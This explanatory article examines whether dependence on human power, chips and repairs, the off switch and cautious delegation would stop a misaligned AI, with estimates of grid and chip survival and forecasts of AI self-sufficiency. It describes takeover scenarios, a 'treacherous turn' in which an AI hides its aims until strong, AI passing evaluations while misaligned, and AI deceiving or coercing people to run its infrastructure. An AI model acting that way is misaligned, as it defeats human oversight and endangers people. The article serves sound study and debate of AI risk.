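# Would AI systems be held back by dependence on human infrastructure and by reluctance to give machines control?

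## What the argument claims and who makes it

For several decades, computer scientists, philosophers and others have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and could even kill everyone. Most of the warnings concern misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Most also concern AI agents, which take actions by themselves, such as running software or placing orders, rather than only answering questions.

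A common reply grants that such a system might exist and denies that it could get very far. Computers run on power, chips and repairs that people supply, people can switch them off, and nobody would put a machine in charge of critical tasks before it had proved reliable. Set out formally, the reply has three premises:

1. **Dependence.** AI systems need people for their physical existence. Without human workers the electricity, spare parts and new chips would run out, and the AI systems would stop.
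2. **Shutdown.** People can turn an AI system off, and would do so if it became dangerous.
3. **Caution.** People will not give an AI system critical tasks until it has proved reliable in tests, in simulation or in lesser work.

If all three hold, a misaligned AI would never reach a position from which it could do great harm, and could not keep such a position if it did.

The caution premise is that machines establish a track record before people delegate safety-critical tasks to them. A track record is evidence of reliability from earlier use, usually in less critical work. Delegation means letting a machine decide or act where a person did so before. A task is safety-critical if an error can kill people or cause very large damage, as in flying an aircraft or running a power grid.

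### Pinker on power and testing

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker put forward both the dependence premise and the caution premise in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 AI collection *Possible Minds*. He uses them against two different fears.

Pinker doubts the older fear that a computer would seek domination. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans combine reasoning with a drive to dominate because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive, but he argues that an intelligent machine need not combine the two. Even if an AI system had a will to power, he says, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it. To improve itself, it would have to build faster processors, the infrastructure that feeds it and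 the robotic parts that connect it to the world. Pinker considers all of this impossible unless its victims "worked to give it control of vast portions of the engineered world". He also advises against building a computer that is malevolent, always on and tamperproof.

The newer fear is that a machine will follow an order literally, with results nobody wanted. An AI system told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and one told to make paper clips might turn everything within reach into paper clips, including human bodies. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting for two reasons. They require designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine to be so foolish that they give it control "without testing how it works". They also require a machine clever enough to rewire brains to misunderstand what people meant by a request. Only the first reason belongs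 to the caution premise. The second is an argument that a very capable AI would not be misaligned in this particular way, but a system could understand perfectly well what people want and still pursue something else.

Pinker cites the safety record of rich societies as evidence of their caution. Deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed rules and designs. He complains that people who predict AI disaster write as if none of this had happened. The record is impressive, and it counts against the idea that engineers would suddenly hand everything to an untested machine. But these societies learned from accidents after they had killed people. That method requires accidents that are frequent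 enough to count and small enough to survive, and neither would be true of a one-time catastrophe.

In his essay, Pinker described the AI of 2019 as a set of narrow programs for problems that need no step-by-step reasoning. That description no longer fits AI, but his argument about dependence is unaffected because he starts by supposing a superintelligent system.

The ongoing dispute intensified in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces this largely to Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. That month the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander called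 Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

### The off switch from Turing to Shermer

The shutdown premise is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2018) treats the remark as satire on dystopian fears. Either way, it is a weak form of the premise, because Turing introduced the off switch with "even if" and did not claim that it would work or go on working. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control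 at some stage.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, has much more confidence in the off switch. His 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who suggested that people would notice a machine takeover in progress and turn the computers off. Shermer also mentions an off switch, nicknamed the "big red button", that Google's AI company DeepMind had worked on. He then cites the engineer Alan Winfield, who argued that there is a problem only if people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it begins to consume resources, and people then fail to pull the plug. Because all of these conditions must be met, Winfield judged the risk improbable, though not impossible.

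Requiring many conditions to hold lowers the odds, but how much depends on how the conditions affect one another. The last condition is that people fail to unplug a system that is already superintelligent and has started taking resources. That may be far more likely than failing to unplug an ordinary computer, and experience with ordinary computers gives little idea of how much more likely.

In a 2024 article for Skeptic, Shermer also argued that people would have time to respond to a dangerous AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. Shermer replies that AI, like most technologies, improves in small increments, so people will see warning signs and be able to "grab the wheel". If an unforeseen motive emerged, he says, they would have time to reprogram the machine.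 This is reasonable for faults people can see, but Bostrom was worried about a system that hides its aims until it no longer needs to, and slow progress does not by itself reveal those aims. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Émile Torres had made a related complaint about Shermer's 2017 column, saying that it brought up machines with misaligned goals but failed to address them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on proving reliability first

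The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of the caution premise in an essay on AI as "normal technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while remaining tools. They argue that an AI system would have to "demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts" long before anyone let it make consequential decisions.

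Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Such a robot would therefore never be put in charge of a factory. Pinker speaks of testing in general, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe a process in which a system gets more responsibility only after behaving well with less. They regard this as a basic feature of how organizations adopt technology, and they support it with evidence of slow diffusion (the spread of a technology into actual use) in safety-critical fields.

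Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim in two ways. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the matter. They discuss a machine that could gain control by appearing aligned during evaluation and early use, then do harm once it has enough power. They accept that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but they see it as an engineering problem on which defenders have advantages, such as being able to inspect the system from the inside. The premise therefore needs both a good track record and some means of telling whether good behavior in minor work will continue in major work.

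### Three outcomes

People who disagree about "AI catastrophe" often have different events in mind, and the premises give stronger reasons to doubt some of them than others. One is human extinction. Another is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will. A takeover might not end in extinction, so the case where people survive it should be considered separately. A third is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their institutions without any seizure of power, because AI does more and more of the work and makes more of the decisions.

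| Premise | Human extinction | AI takeover with people alive | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Main target: the AI system would stop too | Helps only if people refuse to work for it | No obstacle |
| Shutdown | Helps if people act in time | Main target | Little help, as there is no attack to stop |
| Caution | Keeps dangerous means out of reach | Keeps positions of power out of reach | Delays it until machines prove reliable |

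An AI system that killed the people who run its power stations would soon lose its power. Human extinction would therefore be self-defeating for the system, but still possible, since a system might misjudge its own needs or have no aim that required it to last. This dependence is a weaker reason to rule out a takeover that leaves people alive. Human rulers have always lived off the work of their subjects, and an AI system that could pay, deceive or threaten enough people would have staff for its power stations. Pinker covers this case by referring to people's cooperation, not just their survival. But his argument then assumes that enough people would withhold their cooperation at the same time.

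People could stop a takeover or an extermination by shutting the AI systems down, provided that they notice the danger, can reach the switch and agree to use it. In gradual disempowerment, nothing prompts them to do so, because each system does the job its owner bought it for and the owner would lose money by turning it off.

A system without critical tasks can hardly kill or govern, but caution only keeps those tasks from machines that have not proved reliable. A society could follow that rule without a single lapse, delegate to machines that have proved reliable, and still end up with people deciding very little. Ruling that out requires a stronger premise, that people will keep control even of machines that work well. Narayanan and Kapoor hold this stronger view. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, mainly because badly controlled systems will make too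 many errors to be worth using. They also expect AI to bring serious slow-moving harms, including inequality and concentration of power, but think these unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

### How the premises depend on one another

The three barriers are not independent, so together they offer less safety than they would if each had to fail separately. AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs because people currently do those jobs, and the dependence would end if machines took them over. The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that operate enough machinery to keep running and copying themselves if every human died. Whether AI reaches that point depends on whether machines can do the work and whether people let them. The caution premise concerns the second condition. Pinker himself includes that condition when he says the AI is powerless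 unless people work to give it control.

Some of the best-known disaster scenarios take account of AI's dependence on people. In one version of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander wrote with others in 2025, a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity. In the passage that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases its biological weapons. The online post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a reply to Shermer and other skeptics, has the same sequence. A misaligned AI persuades a company to build useful robots, rival powers adopt them in their economies and armies, and the attack comes after the machines can do without human labor. On this view, automating the economy is harder than killing people. Both scenarios assume that AI needs people today, so pointing this out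 does not answer them. The disagreement is over whether people would build, or allow, the machines that end that need. Nate Soares, a prominent writer of such warnings, told The Spectator that some people would do it "gleefully". The magazine's example was Elon Musk's wish to build billions of robots and connect them to the internet.

Shutdown also depends on people being cautious about what they delegate. Turning off a chatbot does its users little harm, but turning off the software that runs a power grid could kill people if nobody still knew how to do the work by hand. Each critical task that people delegate therefore makes shutdown more dangerous. Caution depends on shutdown in turn, since the owners of the paperclip robot in Narayanan and Kapoor's example learn from it only because they can stop it and try again.

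Caution also applies to too few tasks to keep AI systems dependent on people. It covers safety-critical tasks, and many of the jobs that keep AI systems running are not safety-critical. If a robot makes a mistake while replacing a failed server or cleaning a solar panel, the mistake costs money but doesn't kill anyone. A company could automate such jobs for ordinary commercial reasons without asking whether to trust AI with anything critical. Control could then pass from people to machines in small steps that each look reasonable, and AI could stop needing people without anyone having broken the rule about testing first.

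## What people do to keep AI systems running

An AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The computers are mostly servers in data centers, fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. People generate electricity for these servers, cool and repair them, connect them to one another and make their replacements. If people stopped doing some of these jobs, the chips would shut down within days, but stopping others would take years to have a significant effect.

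### Electricity and the grid

A few very large sites hold much of the world's AI computing. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers whose computing hardware can draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The computing hardware at the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, can draw 1,246 megawatts, and the five largest sites together make up 28 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images and permits. Earlier in November, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. About one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, according to the same paper. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 sites held about 44 percent of global AI computing in September 2026. Ownership is more concentrated.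 Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of global AI computing at the end of 2025.

Sites of this size need either the public grid or their own power plants, and both need people. Grid operators must constantly match generation to demand. In North America, the current alternates at 60 hertz (cycles per second), and this frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the overloaded generators slow down. If it falls too far, power plants disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which reduces supply further. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, and people deal with the large ones. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how the frequency in Texas dropped below 59.4 hertz during the winter storm of February 2021, before operators could disconnect enough customers. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported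 that if the whole grid had gone down, operators would have had to bring generators and customers back slowly to avoid further damage.

No one has tested how long a power grid would run with nobody at work. A reader of the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope asked how long the lights would stay on in a zombie apocalypse. Una, who had worked in power plants, gave the column a detailed guess soon after the North American blackout of August 2003.

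| Type of plant | What people do | How long it might run unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Push coal onto conveyors with bulldozers; answer a critical alarm every 1–3 hours | 12–18 hours in many cases |
| Natural gas | Keep up the pressure in the pipelines | 1–3 days |
| Nuclear | Respond to faults; refuel after about 500 days | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Make occasional adjustments | Days or weeks |

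The grid would fail sooner than its best plants, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain on the rest. Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours, and a loss of power across most of the United States and Canada within 24. In the 2003 blackout, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours even though operators were working to contain it.

Una's fuel figures are out of date. Coal supplied about 51 percent of US electricity at the time and now supplies less than a fifth. Gas, wind and solar plants have made up most of the difference, and they need less attention from hour to hour, so a grid today might last somewhat longer. But gas plants would still lose their fuel when the pipelines lost pressure, and most wind and solar farms shut off without a live grid to follow. A reasonable guess is that the grid would last a few days.

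How long a grid kept running would probably depend more on preparation than on the fuel mix. The quick collapse assumes that nobody has prepared the grid, but Una also considered a slower disaster, in which some operators survive and have time to plan. They could split the grid into small islands, cut off whole districts and disable alarms that would otherwise shut plants down. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more before they needed fuel, and hydroelectric plants until some essential part wore out. Coal plants had 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand, which they could stretch to six months or more by reducing output.

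Data centers have backup power for short outages. Batteries supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators commonly have one to three days of fuel on site. After that, someone has to deliver more. A few AI sites run on their own gas turbines, which depend on the same pipelines as other gas plants.

### Cooling, repairs and networks

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps and fans carry away. Many data centers release this heat by evaporating water outside. If coolant stops flowing, the chips slow down and then shut down automatically, usually within minutes. Software controls the cooling from hour to hour, while technicians treat the water, change filters, and fix leaks and pumps. A sealed cooling loop might run unattended for weeks if it had power. An evaporative system would also need the local water supply to keep running,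 and water utilities depend on electricity and staff.

Well-run cooling rarely causes problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, and the cooling system caused two of them.

Repair is far less automated. In most data centers, technicians do it by hand, according to *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* by Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research. Software detects a fault and issues a ticket, and a technician usually deals with it within days, or within hours if it is urgent. When a network link fails, the technician first pulls out the transceiver, a plug-in part that converts signals for the cable, and pushes it back in. This works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, the technician cleans the transceiver and the ends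 of the optical fiber. If that fails, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

Hong and colleagues built robots that can do the reseating and cleaning. One of them inspects the eight fiber cores of a cable in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and asks for human help if it cannot confirm that the parts are clean. The team ranked automation from level 0, where technicians do everything, to level 4, where robots do every repair without supervision. Their robots fell between levels 2 and 3, and they thought a fully self-maintaining data center was many years away.

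By August 2026, Meta was testing robots for a wider range of jobs, including swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power to equipment (TechRepublic, *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, 2026). One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-handling robot could take over as much as 80 percent of some technicians' work, according to Techstrong IT. But Meta found that robots were not yet suited to the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are built for AI.

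*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for a data center in space, where technicians can hardly go. Robots do the standard work, and other robots arrive to replace broken ones. The design still relies on people for the first assembly of anything new and for rare mechanical, fluid and structural failures, which are the hardest repairs to automate.

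How well an unattended data center coped with faults would depend on what its computers were doing. A system that answers users runs as many separate copies, so a broken server stops only a few of them. Training a new model is more fragile because thousands of GPUs work in lockstep, and one fault can halt them all. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes when 100,000 GPUs are used. Software handles most of these failures by removing the faulty server and restarting the job. It is much worse at handling silent errors, in which a chip keeps running but calculates incorrectly. Meta's engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, in investigations that took several hours to several days. Without people, a large training run might therefore continue for a while and then stall, or keep going and produce a damaged model.

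The network inside a data center would last longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba showing that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, or less than 1 percent a year. Outside the building, crews repair fiber lines after storms and digging accidents, and ships repair undersea cables. Without these connections, a data center could still compute, but an AI system there could not direct machines or people elsewhere.

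### Making new chips

Cotra set out the manufacturing chain in an essay of January 2026. AI systems that had to reproduce without people would need to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, put up buildings for the finished chips and construct power sources for them. Human workers do or supervise all of this today, and at several steps there are very few suppliers:

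- **Quartz.** Much of the purest quartz, which goes into the crucibles for melting silicon, comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina.
- **Wafers.** Five companies make most of the world's silicon wafers, and the two largest are Japanese.
- **Lithography.** The most advanced chips require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML, with more than 40,000 employees, is the only one that sells them.
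- **Fabrication and packaging.** The Taiwanese company TSMC, with more than 80,000 employees, makes most advanced AI chips. It also does much of the packaging, which joins each processor to its memory.
- **Memory.** Nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory in these packages comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Chip factories are already among the most automated workplaces, with overhead vehicles carrying wafers between machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate what the remaining workers contribute. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there mainly to step in when something breaks. Much of what these workers know is tacit knowledge that no one has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from causing a particular defect. Lee thinks that if everyone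 in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again. This is his intuition, and he says he does not know the industry well. An AI system would face the same problem unless it had learned these details beforehand.

Without people, a chip factory would probably stop within days even if it had power, because its machines need frequent adjustment and a steady supply of gases and chemicals. The shutdown would have little effect on AI systems at first. A data center needs new chips only to grow or to replace those that fail, so its computing capacity would shrink at the rate its existing chips wore out.

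The mines, ships, trucks and warehouses behind these factories employ many more people, and their work is harder to automate because it is spread across many places. Lee mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and others who crawl through tight spaces to connect them. Machines may do 99 percent of a job and still need a person on site to do the rest. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, he says, someone has to be at that mine. Spare parts are a more immediate need than new chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and many of these failures required repair by the vendor.

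### How long the existing chips would last

Suppose that no one makes or repairs chips, and that chips fail at a constant yearly rate L. If N0 chips work at the start, the number that still work after t years is

N(t) = N0 × e^(−Lt)

Half of them will have failed after 0.693/L years, so everything depends on L.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training. Tom's Hardware attributes 148 of them to GPU faults and 72 to GPU memory, on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. Those two causes add up to 220 interruptions, a rate of about 9 a year for every 100 GPUs.

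Newer data from Meta suggest a lower figure. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, about 32 percent of them caused by faults in the GPUs or their memory. Meta usually puts eight GPUs in a server, which makes L about 0.03. L would rise to 0.05 if we also counted every failure in another category, which includes some GPU faults as well as storage drive faults.

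An interruption does not always mean a dead chip, so even these rates may be too high. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarting on the same hardware was enough to resume training after 22.7 percent of failures at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and another, of 256 GPUs, in which it was enough after 73 percent. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. L would be about 0.22 if every failure had destroyed a GPU, but the 17 include faults in connections and other parts.

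Two analyses draw different conclusions about how long GPUs last from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. The economic model *GATE* (2025) sets L at 0.3 because Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before they failed. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95 percent of GPUs in the best-cooled part of Titan survived for three years. At six years, survival ranged from just over 60 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on how close the GPUs were to the cold air. With L at 0.3, only 41 percent would have survived for three years. The average of 2.8 years may cover only the GPUs that failed, which would make it a poor guide to the rest.

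Other evidence suggests that AI chips can last a long time. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) say Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full use. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand GPUs of a 2018 model and ran it for a year. However, they had removed weak units beforehand and added 10 percent more GPUs as spares, so a random sample of old chips might do worse.

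A chip is useless if the server around it fails. IBM's monthly failure rates of 2 to 5 percent, which cover all hardware, correspond to an L of 0.24 to 0.6. The table uses the upper end as a worst case, in which nobody moves working chips out of broken servers.

| Yearly failure rate L | Basis | Half have failed after | Still working after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Newer Meta data | 23 years | 97% | 74% |
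| 0.09 | Llama 3 | 8 years | 91% | 41% |
| 0.3 | *GATE* | 2.3 years | 74% | 5% |
| 0.6 | IBM, all hardware, upper end | 1.2 years | 55% | 0.2% |

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has computing power equal to 1,475,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the Llama 3 failure rate, the equivalent of 600,000 would still work after ten years and 16,000 after fifty, though the fifty-year figure is probably too high because a constant rate ignores aging. Either way, electricity would fail first. The grid and the backup generators would last only days, and cooling would stop with them, whereas more than half of the hardware would survive the first year even in the worst case.

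The argument that AI systems depend on people therefore rests far more on power plants than on chip factories. A blackout would leave nearly all of the chips intact, so any person or machine that could restore power could use them again.

### How many people it takes

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Lee accepted the figure in their conversation, though he had said earlier that he did not know whether a mostly automated economy would need millions of people or hundreds of millions. No detailed count appears to exist. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain, count the workers, machines and power plants at each step, and track how the number of people changes over time.

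Anyone making such a count would have to decide which workers to include. Relatively few are specialists, since TSMC and ASML together employ well under 200,000 people. Most of the tens of millions would have to come from mining, energy, transport and general manufacturing, which serve AI along with everything else. AI uses tens of gigawatts, around 1 percent of the world's electricity, so its proportional share of power workers would be small. But a power line or a copper mine has to be whole to be useful, so a proportional count could leave out workers AI depends on. If the count includes everyone whose absence would eventually stop the supply chain, it also includes the farmers and doctors who keep the other workers alive, and the total could exceed Cotra's guess.

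The number of people needed also depends on what AI systems have to do. A small crew with a hydroelectric dam and a stock of spare parts might keep some existing chips running for a year, but making new chips indefinitely requires something close to the present world economy.

### If everyone disappeared at once

Writers on AI safety have debated a thought experiment in which every human dies at once and the AI systems remain. One side holds that the AI systems would soon stop working. Chips, robots and solar equipment all rely on an industrial economy for parts and upkeep, and would degrade within weeks or months without it. The grid would fail within days, and the chips would lose power within two weeks at most. Any AI that survived would have so little computing power and such poor access to raw materials that it might need 300 to 3,000 years or more to make robots again.

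Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies by imagining a much smaller system, in which a single chip runs an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and is connected to a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels, and each new set supports another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another. Solar panels can work for 30 years and GPUs perhaps for decades, especially if the AI keeps them clean and cool. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but Byrnes thinks the AI could get around that with car batteries and common parts, as a resourceful electrical engineer could.

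This gives the AI time to rebuild a simpler chip industry. Byrnes suggests that it could draw circuits with electron beams, which is much slower than ASML's method but needs far simpler machines. Human companies would never pay for square kilometers of warehouses full of these machines, but an AI with no competitors and no deadline might build them. One of his critics, who had assumed that the AI would depend on the grid, conceded after hearing the details that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

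They still disagreed about how much computing a dangerous AI would need. Byrnes assumes that a future system could match a human mind, including its ability to keep learning, on about one chip or less. His critic expects the first such systems to need much more computing power, along with the fast connections found only in data centers. In that case, chips scattered among houses and offices would be little use.

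Running one AI chip on solar power takes far less equipment than running a large data center. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. A 400-watt panel averages perhaps 80 watts over nights, clouds and seasons, so running the chip around the clock takes about nine panels and some batteries, roughly what fits on a house. Powering the computing hardware at the Colossus 2 data center would take about 16 million panels.

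Experience with old hardware gives each side some support. Cao and colleagues ran a language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, on GPUs that now cost about $60 each. Running the model takes only sixteen of these GPUs, which would need around 60 solar panels for power. The team passed data between neighboring GPUs at about 25 gigabits per second, which is modest for a data center but many times faster than most home internet connections, so the robots would have to bring the chips together in one place. The model was also far weaker than the best systems of 2026 and nowhere near as capable as John von Neumann. Byrnes probably overestimates the supply of chips, too. He speaks of hundreds of millions of GPUs in big data centers, but Nvidia shipped a little over 3 million to data centers in 2023, according to Cao and colleagues.

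For the AI systems of December 2026, the first side is right. The strongest models run in large data centers that would lose power within days, and they have no robots ready to wire up solar panels. Byrnes describes a possible future system that needs little computing and already has capable robots within reach of off-grid power. If someone had prepared even one such site in advance, the collapse of the grid would not shut the system down.

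## Whether AI and robots could come to maintain themselves

Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation group METR, gave her full definition of AI self-sufficiency in a January 2026 essay. It covers AI systems and their physical infrastructure, meaning the chips they run on, the industries that make and power the chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. To be self-sufficient, the AI systems would have to be able to "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died.

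Cotra's definition requires AI systems to be able to maintain themselves indefinitely, which is demanding. The machines would have to replace each part as it wore out, find new energy and raw materials as the old sources ran out, and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra expects that this would eventually require science that people have not discovered. AI systems that ran for fifty years after human extinction and then broke down would not meet the definition, so AI could become able to outlast humanity well before meeting it.

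The definition also depends on what people let AI do. An AI system might be capable of building and repairing power plants through robots while people went on doing that work themselves. If everyone then died, the system might not have the robots to take over. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as the technology allows, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back for more than a couple of years. The industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business, and an AI company could take over the work of a supplier that automated too slowly. She says anyone who expects slower automation has a real disagreement with her about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect it to be slower, but their evidence of slow diffusion comes from safety-critical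 fields.

### Forecasts from five years to more than a century

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee told her that twenty years is the soonest that sounds plausible to him, and he puts the chance of it happening by then below 10 percent. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

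Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she expects AI systems to become better than the best human experts, in the early 2030s, at any task people can do remotely on a computer. She expects the systems to then use human labor to build robotic bodies. Within perhaps a year or two, they would control enough machines to run chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials. She is very unsure how hard that last stage would be.

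Lee bases his reasoning on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere, which still hasn't happened. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held the company back. Once someone has a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years for 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies to spread around the world. That leaves 30 to 40 of his fifty years for inventing the prototype and clearing other obstacles. The two forecasters therefore disagree more about when a good robot will exist than about how fast factories can copy it.

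Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo tried a more systematic method in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024). He asked ChatGPT what technologies AI and robots would need to survive physically without human help. From its answers and his own knowledge, he listed 21 technologies in five groups: upkeep and replication of hardware, resource management, sensing, learning, and communication. The list includes spare parts, self-repair, and ethical judgment. He then had chatbots rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few years at most) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They did this for four conditions: people helping on site, people helping from a distance, no people on Earth, and no people in space.

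In four of the five runs, the estimated difficulty rose steadily as human help decreased. For AI systems alone on Earth, two runs gave a century or more for many of the technologies, and two gave several decades to a century for most of them. Self-replication was among the hardest in every run. The fifth run, with Google's Gemini, reversed the order and rated space without people as the easiest case. Yamakawa offers reasons why this might be right, such as plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulations, but it seems at least as likely that the chatbot misread the scale.

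Yamakawa himself warns against putting much trust in these predictions, and the chatbots had no evidence about robotics beyond what people had already written. The "more than a century" result also applies only to AI systems that develop the technologies by themselves, whereas thousands of human engineers are developing them today. With people helping on site, the ratings imply several decades, which is closer to Lee's forecast than to Cotra's.

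### Brains or bodies

Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but most do little useful work. Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra suspects the main problem is the robots' software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful at once, and AI systems would have more bodies to operate every year. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he thinks the robots' bodies would still be inadequate.

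One of his reasons is that the human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. He says a robot can dance fairly easily but has trouble picking something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record the signals behind human dexterity, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot on them. Others reply that self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Cotra does not know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, or whether the obstacle is knowledge or just cost.

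Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, even if people had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. This weakens his case, because the redesign would take a lot of money and time but would not require an invention.

His other reason is durability. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, and a cut finger heals. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Alexander's co-authors on *AI 2027*, answered this kind of objection in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He pointed out that after a century of aviation, planes still can't heal as birds do, yet they are enormously useful. That is a good reply to doubts about whether robots will be useful, but a weaker one to doubts about whether they could maintain themselves,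 because people repair the planes.

Remote control can help show whether a robot is limited by its software or its body. If a skilled person can do a job through the robot's cameras and hands, the robot needs only better software to do it alone; otherwise, it needs a better body. Reports from Chinese factories suggest that both limit the robots there. Robots trained on one material struggle with another, which is mostly a software problem, while heat and worn components are problems with the body.

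### What humanoid robots do today

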